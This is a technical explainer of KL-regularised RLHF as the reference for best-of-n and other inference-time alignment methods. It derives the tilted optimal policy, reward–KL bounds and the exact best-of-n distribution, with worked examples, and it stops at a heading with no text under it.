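# KL-regularised RLHF as the benchmark for best-of-n and other inference-time alignment methods

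## The KL-regularised objective and the methods compared with it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using human judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. Most versions also penalise moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, hence the name KL-regularised RLHF.

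Other methods leave the language model unchanged and improve its answers at inference time. The simplest, best-of-n sampling, draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers usually judge these methods against KL-regularised RLHF, because both seek a higher score while limiting how far they move from the same starting model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

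### Policies and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, the complete response is the action, and the reward arrives once, at the end. In the standard set-up the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the problem has a single step and the policy is a distribution over responses. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

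A reward model r(x, y) turns a prompt and a response into one number. Developers fit it to comparisons because absolute scores are hard to collect consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) initially asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another and that scores drifted as the model changed.

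The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the comparisons to the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preference, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Fitting consists of minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Only differences matter here. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so developers fix the zero point by convention: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

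A reward model never fits human preferences perfectly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The learned score is therefore a proxy reward, and testing whether optimisation helped requires a different score that is treated as the truth, called a gold reward.

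### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over the new policy's own responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E over y from π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose only two responses exist, one helpful and one unhelpful, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. A new policy that gives the helpful response 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives the helpful response has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy gave the helpful response only 1% of the time, that same policy would have a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Moving probability onto responses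 that the reference policy rarely gives therefore adds much more divergence than dropping one of two common responses altogether.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Exchanging the two policies in the 90% example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so a reported KL needs a direction. It also needs some indication of response length, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. For example, 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens makes 10 nats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training setup, which also works at the token level. Each token receives a penalty estimated from the difference of log-probabilities, and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response.

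### The objective in two forms

The penalised form of the problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

and the constrained form is

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K.

Here β is the KL penalty and K is the KL budget. Both expressions average over prompts. A larger β or a smaller K keeps the policy closer to the reference.

In the two-response example, suppose the helpful response has a reward of 1 and the unhelpful one 0. With β = 1, always being helpful scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 on the objective, less than the reference policy's 0.5. The best policy gives the helpful response about 73% of the time and scores 0.62. With β = 0.1, the best policy is helpful more than 99.9% of the time. In general, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), known as the "tilted policy".

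The two forms lead to the same family of policies, because each budget K that binds corresponds to some value of β. K is easier to compare across studies because it is measured in nats, whereas β is measured in reward per nat and so depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the best policy unchanged, so a β of 0.05 in one study may not be comparable to a β of 0.05 in another. (Some papers also write β for the inverse quantity.) Even within one project, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training by at most 2% per step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful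 text.

### What the penalty is for, and where it came from

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, mostly from the reference policy and similar models, so little data supports its scores outside that range. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty, it produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks. Later experiments measured a milder and more common form of this failure, overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

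The other purpose is to keep abilities that the reward does not measure. In the same project, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, which on its own would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent text because it stayed near the reference policy, but the content was of the worst kind the labellers' instructions described.

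Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat a small divergence as a sign that the reference policy's capabilities largely survive, but how well this holds is an empirical question. Lambert describes supporting evidence from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who compared several kinds of fine-tuning and found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely followed the divergence between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96). However, they measured divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's responses, so the result supports the general idea more than the exact quantity in the objective. InstructGPT's performance on public language benchmarks fell even though its training included a KL penalty, so its developers added a third term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

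Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from work by Jaques and others in 2017 and 2019 on music generation and dialogue. They combined it with a reward learned from human comparisons and a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They wrote that the KL term stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model has seen. They also tried best-of-n as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions, using what became the standard sequence of supervised training on demonstrations, fitting a reward model to rankings, and reinforcement learning with the penalty.

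### PPO and DPO

All three projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the reinforcement learning step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and several passes of small updates raise the probability of choices that did better than a second network, the value function, had predicted. Clipping removes the incentive to move any of these probabilities by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, within a round. For RLHF, developers replace the plain score with r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which builds the KL penalty into the reward. The original PPO paper contains a different KL penalty, which measures the distance from the previous round's policy. It keeps individual steps small but does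 not limit total drift from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the exact solution, which assigns an optimal policy to each reward function, and inverted it. Any policy then implies a reward, β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference:

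−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. DPO and PPO have the same target policy, but PPO trains on new responses sampled as the policy changes, while DPO trains only on the responses in a fixed data set.

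### Best-of-n and the reward–KL curve

Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For a prompt x, it draws n independent responses from π_ref, computes r(x, y) for each and returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 1, it is the reference policy. In the two-response example, it fails only when all n draws are unhelpful, so n = 4 gives the helpful response 94% of the time. Transforming the reward in a way that preserves the ranking of responses does not affect best-of-n's output, but it can change the policy that maximises the penalised objective.

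The procedure defines a new distribution over responses without training a new policy. This distribution has its own expected reward and divergence from π_ref, so it can be plotted alongside a trained model. The usual plot is the reward–KL curve, with divergence on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical. Some versions replace reward with win rate, the probability that people or an automated judge prefer the policy's response to another policy's, counting ties as half a win.

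Trained methods and best-of-n produce their points differently. For a trained method, each point is a model. Researchers choose β or a target divergence, train the model, sample responses to test prompts, and average the reward and the log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs for one such plot, with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and evaluated each run every 100 steps. For best-of-n, each point is a choice of n, and researchers usually calculate its divergence from a formula in n that gives an upper bound. Stiennon and colleagues list settings that show where the points fall, all for the same 1.3-billion-parameter reference policy and the same reward model.

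| Method | Setting | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 128 | 3.9 |
| Best-of-n | n = 512 | 5.2 |
| PPO | β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
| PPO | β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| PPO | β = 0.05 | 19.0 |

PPO and best-of-n overlap only at the lower end of the KL axis. Halving β took PPO from 3.8 to 19 nats, while multiplying n by 64 moved best-of-n by 4. By the same formula, best-of-n would need nearly half a billion samples per prompt to reach 19 nats. A claim that one curve lies above the other therefore applies only to small divergences, unless the researchers have extended one of the curves by calculation.

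### The ideal baseline and the trained baseline

Papers use "the RLHF baseline" to mean two things. The ideal baseline is the tilted policy, computed exactly or closely approximated. By definition, no policy earns more expected reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The trained baseline is a model produced with PPO, DPO or a similar algorithm, and it may fall short of the ideal for reasons such as too little training, poor settings or limited data.

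Ziegler and colleagues plotted PPO against the ideal policy, using a small model and a known reward, a sentiment classifier. They estimated the ideal by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, the length of their main experiments, PPO remained well below the estimated ideal, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate was practical only at modest divergences, because at larger ones samples from the reference policy seldom include the responses that the ideal policy would favour.

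The sentiment experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, where a classifier again served as the true reward, indirectly shows a similar shortfall. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since the ideal curve cannot lie below DPO's, that version of PPO fell short of the ideal by at least the gap between PPO and DPO. An inference-time method could have beaten this PPO baseline and still been far from optimal.

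Sometimes the trained baseline is even weaker. For a dialogue task, the same researchers tested a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it outperformed the untuned base model. They instead used best-of-128, an inference-time method, as a rough stand-in for PPO-level performance.

### What a comparison can hold equal

Six quantities can differ between best-of-n and a trained policy, and a study has to choose which of them to match.

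- KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the reference. On a reward–KL curve PPO loses. For someone who only reads the summaries it is a tie.
- Reward model. PPO and best-of-n can use the same one. DPO has no separate reward model, so a contest between DPO and best-of-n also tests an implied reward against an explicit one.
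- Metric. Average reward, win rate and human preference can disagree. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO 47% of the time under one prompt and 54% under another that also asked about concision, while human judges preferred it 58% of the time.
- Tuning effort. PPO has many settings, and best-of-n has little beyond n and the sampling temperature. An untuned PPO run is a poor guide to what the objective can deliver.
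- Training compute. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. Best-of-n needs a reward model and no further training.
- Inference compute. A trained policy answers with one response, whereas best-of-n generates and scores n of them for every query.

No study can match all six at once. If both methods may generate only one response per query, best-of-n is the same as the reference policy. If the trained policy may also generate n responses and keep the best, the comparison is between best-of-n sampling from the trained policy and from the reference policy, and it no longer tests training against sampling.

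## The exact optimum and why it became the usual comparison point

Written out in full for a prompt x, the tilted policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, call the formula well known. Its derivation also shows exactly how much any other policy loses, which is what makes it useful as a benchmark.

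### Deriving the tilted policy

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation, and write J(π) for the penalised objective. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Because r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

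The expression in square brackets is Z·π*(y). Substituting it and separating out Z gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z is the same for every policy. Since the KL divergence vanishes only when π equals π*, the tilted policy is the only maximiser, its score is β·log Z, and every other policy falls short by

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

The derivation needs Z to be finite, which holds for any bounded reward. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) go through the same steps line by line in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. The shortfall is a divergence from π to the tilted policy, whereas the penalty in the objective is a divergence from π to the reference policy.

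The identity also holds token by token, so small errors in next-token probabilities accumulate over a long answer. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states the step-by-step version for general multi-step problems, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the identity to an agent's whole trajectory.

Comparing two responses shows what tilting does:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β).

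If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first over the second by e, about 2.7. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. A response that the reference policy never gives still has probability zero, however high its reward. Ji and colleagues point out that any policy that produces such a response scores minus infinity on the objective.

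### A coin example

In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, tilting with β = 1 gives the worse response a weight of 0.5 and the better one a weight of 0.5·e, or 1.359. The weights sum to Z = 1.859, so the better response has a probability of 73.1%. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.111 nats, and the objective is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620, which equals log Z.

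The last column equals the gap between each policy's objective and 0.620, as the shortfall identity implies when β is 1.

| Probability of the better response | KL from reference | Objective | KL from tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| 73.1% (tilted) | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.088 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

The result depends heavily on how often the reference policy already gives the better response. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same tilt would raise that to 2.7%. Reaching 73.1% would require β to fall to about 0.18, and the divergence would be 2.8 nats instead of 0.111.

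### From a penalty to a budget

The strength of the tilt is t = 1/β. As t increases, expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, and KL divergence from the reference rises at t times that variance. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove the KL result in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. Unless all responses have the same reward, the divergence therefore keeps increasing as β falls, so each attainable KL budget K matches exactly one β.

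In the coin example, the KL divergence is 0.030 nats at β = 2, 0.111 at β = 1, 0.328 at β = 0.5 and 0.603 at β = 0.25. It approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats, as β goes to zero and the probability of the better response goes to one. A KL budget above ln 2 doesn't bind, because there is no more reward to gain.

Dividing one rate by the other shows that the tilted policy's reward–KL curve has slope β, so a small increase in the KL budget raises reward by β units per nat. Since β shrinks as the budget grows, each further nat adds less reward.

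The β that matches a given K depends on the reward function and the reference policy. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible responses. They kept the reference policy, the range of rewards and β the same, and changed only which responses earned the high rewards. The tilted policy's divergence was fairly small when common responses earned the high rewards and much larger when rare ones did.

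When the KL budget is an average over prompts, the best policy uses the same β for every prompt. It moves further from the reference model on prompts where the rewards of likely responses vary a lot, and hardly moves where they are all about the same. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) instead sets the same budget for each prompt, which makes β vary. When average reward is plotted against average KL, this second policy can do no better than the first and usually does slightly worse.

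### Why no method can do better

Suppose the tilted policy for some β has a KL divergence of exactly K, and let π be any other policy. Writing out both objectives in the shortfall identity and rearranging gives

E over π* of [r] − E over π of [r] = β·[K − KL(π‖π_ref)] + β·KL(π‖π*).

If π stays within the budget, neither term on the right can be negative, so π cannot have a higher expected reward than the tilted policy. Their expected rewards are equal only if π is the tilted policy.

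This argument holds however π produces its responses. PPO, best-of-n, a search procedure and a person who edits the model's drafts all define a distribution over responses, so the ceiling applies to each. If a point on a plot lies above the exact curve, the reward or divergence reported for that point is wrong, perhaps because of sampling error.

Researchers can therefore use the tilted policy as a standard that doesn't depend on any particular training run. In small problems, they can compute it exactly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) does this for three responses with reference probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and plots sampling methods against the exact curve.

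Learning theorists also use the tilted policy as the comparison point for a learner that has to discover the rewards by trial and error. Ji and colleagues add up the learner's shortfall from that policy over T rounds. The total grows roughly as (log T)² with a strong KL penalty and roughly as √T with a weak one. They caution that a learner can do very well on this measure without collecting the most reward, so the choice of benchmark affects which algorithms look good.

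The equation above also shows how close a near-optimal method must be to the tilted policy. If a method stays within the budget and its expected reward is at most ε below the ceiling, then

KL(π‖π*) ≤ ε/β.

This is Lemma 2 of Yang and colleagues, who write α for 1/β. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on differences in probability in terms of KL divergence, then implies that the two policies' probabilities for any event differ by at most about 7 percentage points. A method that achieves nearly the maximum reward for its KL must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of responses as the exact solution. Yang and colleagues used the lemma to prove that best-of-n and the tilted policy become equivalent in a certain limit.

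The guarantee is much weaker when β is small. With β = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 2 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit how much the distributions differ. Two methods could then have similar rewards and KL divergences but give quite different answers.

### How fast reward can rise with divergence

The exact curve depends on the reward function, but a simple limit covers many cases. Its proof starts from the entropy inequality, which says that for any function f of the response,

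E over π of [f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E over π_ref of [exp(f)].

By the derivation above, no policy can score more than log Z on the objective when the reward is f and β = 1.

Now suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Set f = t·(r − μ) for some positive t. For a normal distribution, the last term of the inequality is t²σ²/2. If π has a divergence of at most K, dividing by t gives

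gain in expected reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this short proof and adds a separate limit set by the amount of preference data. When rewards are normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the bound exactly. Tilting shifts the whole reward distribution up by σ²/β without changing its spread, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence: 2 nats raises the mean reward by two standard deviations, and 8 nats raises it by four.

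The proof needs only an upper bound on the average of exp(t·(r − μ)), so it also covers sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any reward confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian, with σ equal to half the interval's width. For the coin, σ is 0.5. At β = 1, the bound on the gain is 0.236 and the tilted policy achieves 0.231. At β = 0.25, the bound is 0.549 but the policy gains 0.482, because it already picks the better response almost every time and the gain can't grow much more.

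Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed this limit, because it depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy. The limit is higher when the rewards have heavier tails. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails are somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian ones, it has an extra term proportional to K, so the possible gain in reward can be considerably larger when K is large. This matters in practice because most reward models compute their score with a final linear layer, which does not bound it. Whether a particular reward model has sub-Gaussian tails has to be tested empirically, which is difficult because responses in the tail are rarely sampled.

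### The objective as Bayesian inference

Tilting has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the objective this way, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the tilted policy as the posterior.

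Their simplest case has β = 1 and a reward r equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a response sampled from the reference policy is inoffensive. The tilted policy π* is the reference policy conditioned on inoffensiveness. The objective is a lower bound on log Z, known as an evidence lower bound, and the gap is KL(π‖π*). Variational inference raises such a bound by adjusting an approximate posterior, so on this reading PPO with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference.

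β then determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as treating the observation as absolute truth. At that extreme, the policy gives only the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be a bad outcome even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because a language model should keep a varied distribution of responses. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity from reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

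The Bayesian reading also explains why one benchmark can serve both trained models and inference-time methods. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. Fine-tuning approximates the target by changing the model's weights, while decoding-time methods try to sample from it without changing them. The simplest such method discards unacceptable responses and draws again. A poor result can come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation, and comparing a method with the tilted policy tests only the approximation.

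In the same paper, Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. Reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, they argue, while a method that minimises a different divergence from a target distribution, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularised training. This is a reasonable case for thinking in terms of target distributions, but it doesn't show that exp(r/β) is the right evidence. A reward model fitted to comparisons is not a likelihood in the ordinary sense, and developers choose β themselves. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings and does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and others, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence during training. The bound in Mroueh's later paper has the same square-root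 shape, but an upper bound alone cannot explain why training runs follow it.

### What the ceiling does not cover

The tilted policy is optimal for a particular reward function, measure of success and measure of drift, and changing any of these changes the optimum.

Tilting by a proxy reward gives the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but not necessarily the most gold reward. That would require tilting by the gold reward itself, which nobody has. Another policy with the same divergence can therefore score lower on the proxy and higher on the gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites an experiment in which an explicit KL penalty produced more proxy reward at the same distance from the starting model but no additional gold reward.

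Win rate against the reference policy depends only on how responses rank, so the policy that maximises it at a given KL divergence tilts by each response's rank rather than its reward. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. Tilting by reward with β = 5 gives an average reward of 7.82 and a win rate of 72.2%, at a divergence of 0.40 nats. Tilting by rank to the same divergence gives an average reward of 7.65 and a win rate of 73.0%. A method can therefore beat the usual tilted policy on win rate without contradicting the theorem, which is about average reward.

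Limiting drift with a measure other than KL leads to a different best policy. Mroueh shows that some Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case, can give a tighter upper bound on reward. He connects this to experiments by Wang and others, who trained with related divergences and saw smaller reward gains than with KL. A policy that is optimal for its KL may also have forgotten more than another policy with the same KL.

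The objective has no term for computation, so two methods can reach the same point on the curve with very different amounts of it. The tilted policy usually can't be computed exactly because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Outside small problems, researchers have to approximate the policy by sampling or training, which introduces error and also takes computation.

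## What best-of-n does to the distribution of responses

Best-of-n has an exact distribution that, unlike the tilted policy, needs no sum over every possible response.

### The exact distribution

For a given prompt, assume no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy π_ref scores no higher than response y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y).

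The winner of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The probability that the winner is y itself is therefore

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In their proof, Beirami and colleagues order the responses from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1 and give each a segment as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy then amounts to picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the response whose segment contains the rightmost of n such points.

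For three responses with reference probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the formula gives:

| Response | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Middle | 60% | 64.8% | 18.5% |
| Best | 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |

The middle response gains at first, mostly at the expense of the worst one, and then loses to the best one as n grows.

Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, and the probability of that is at most n·π_ref(y). So no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from that policy cannot exceed log n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit in a different way in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

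When several responses share a reward, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is the probability that best-of-n returns a response from that group. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the relative probabilities within the group are the same as under the reference policy.

### KL divergence and win rate when every response is rare

Most long responses have a tiny probability, so F(y) and F⁻(y) are almost equal. Call their common value Q(y). It is the response's percentile rank, the share of the reference policy's output that scores below it. The exact distribution then becomes

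π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) ≈ n·Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹·π_ref(y).

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this version to compare best-of-n with the tilted policy. Both reweight the reference policy, the tilted policy by an exponential of the reward and best-of-n by a power of the rank. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely, the median response becomes half as likely, and all responses above the 63rd percentile become more likely.

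The rank of a random draw from the reference policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the rank u of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the simplest example. The response is itself a random number between 0 and 1, and larger numbers earn more reward, so best-of-n returns the largest of n such numbers.

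The log-ratio of the two policies at rank u is log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), so the KL divergence is

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹·[log n + (n−1)·log u] du = log n − (n−1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that the average of log u under this density is −1/n. A response of rank u beats a random draw from the reference policy with probability u, so the win rate is

∫₀¹ u·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n+1).

We can also derive the win rate without calculus. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses and assign n of them to best-of-n and one to the reference policy. Each response is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

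| n | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.174 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 99.9% |

These win rates assume that the judge is the same reward model that selected the response. People, or a different reward model, will usually prefer the best-of-n response less often.

Neither expression depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward. Researchers can therefore place best-of-n on the horizontal axis of a reward–KL plot without computing any probabilities, which helps explain the formula's popularity. At large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, roughly the point at which the company's reinforcement learning runs began to lose true reward.

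The same post explains why the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n. Sampling at random from the top 1/n of the distribution, as rewind-and-repeat sampling does with a suitable threshold, would give a divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n has a lower divergence because its winner sometimes falls below the top 1/n, and for large n the difference is almost one nat.

The size of the divergence depends heavily on its direction. Mroueh derives expressions for other measures of drift, including the KL divergence of the reference policy from best-of-n, which is n − 1 − log n. At n = 64 this is 58.8 nats, against 3.2 in the usual direction, because best-of-64 almost never gives the mediocre responses that make up most of the reference policy's output. The evidence on forgetting described earlier also used this direction, so it does not show that best-of-64 preserves abilities as well as 3.2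 nats might suggest.

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

The derivation above treats rank as continuous, which requires that no single response have positive probability, but a language model gives positive probability to every response it can produce. OpenAI's 2022 post stated this condition as a requirement that the distribution have no point masses. Mroueh lists several papers that treated the formula as an equality for language models, including the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues.

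Beirami and colleagues corrected this in a paper first posted in 2024 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They proved that log n − (n−1)/n is an upper bound on the true divergence for every n and every prompt, so it is also an upper bound on the average divergence over prompts.

The excess comes from unevenness within each segment of the line, where the rightmost of n points is more likely to fall near the right-hand end than near the left. The continuous formula counts this unevenness as part of the divergence, even though every point in a segment stands for the same response. The exact calculation averages the density over each segment, which by Jensen's inequality cannot increase the divergence.

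Mroueh proves the same bound using the data processing inequality, under which passing two random quantities through the same procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the procedure turns a rank into a response. The proof also covers tied rewards, which Beirami and colleagues' proof excludes and which Mroueh considers the more realistic case.

The coin from the earlier sections, with two equally likely responses and rewards of 0 and 1, shows how large the error can be. Best-of-4 gives the better response 93.75% of the time, so its divergence is

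0.9375·ln(0.9375/0.5) + 0.0625·ln(0.0625/0.5) = 0.589 − 0.130 = 0.459 nats,

whereas the formula gives 0.636.

| n | True KL (nats) | KL from the formula | True win rate | n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 75.0% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.174 | 75.0% | 98.5% |

Once best-of-n gives the better response almost every time, increasing n barely changes the distribution. The true divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

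Beirami and colleagues also proved that n/(n+1) is only an upper bound on the win rate. The coin's win rate never exceeds 75% because the reference policy also gives the better response half the time, and each of those ties counts as half a win. In general, if the reference policy gives the best response with probability ε, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2 as n grows.

### When the formula is accurate

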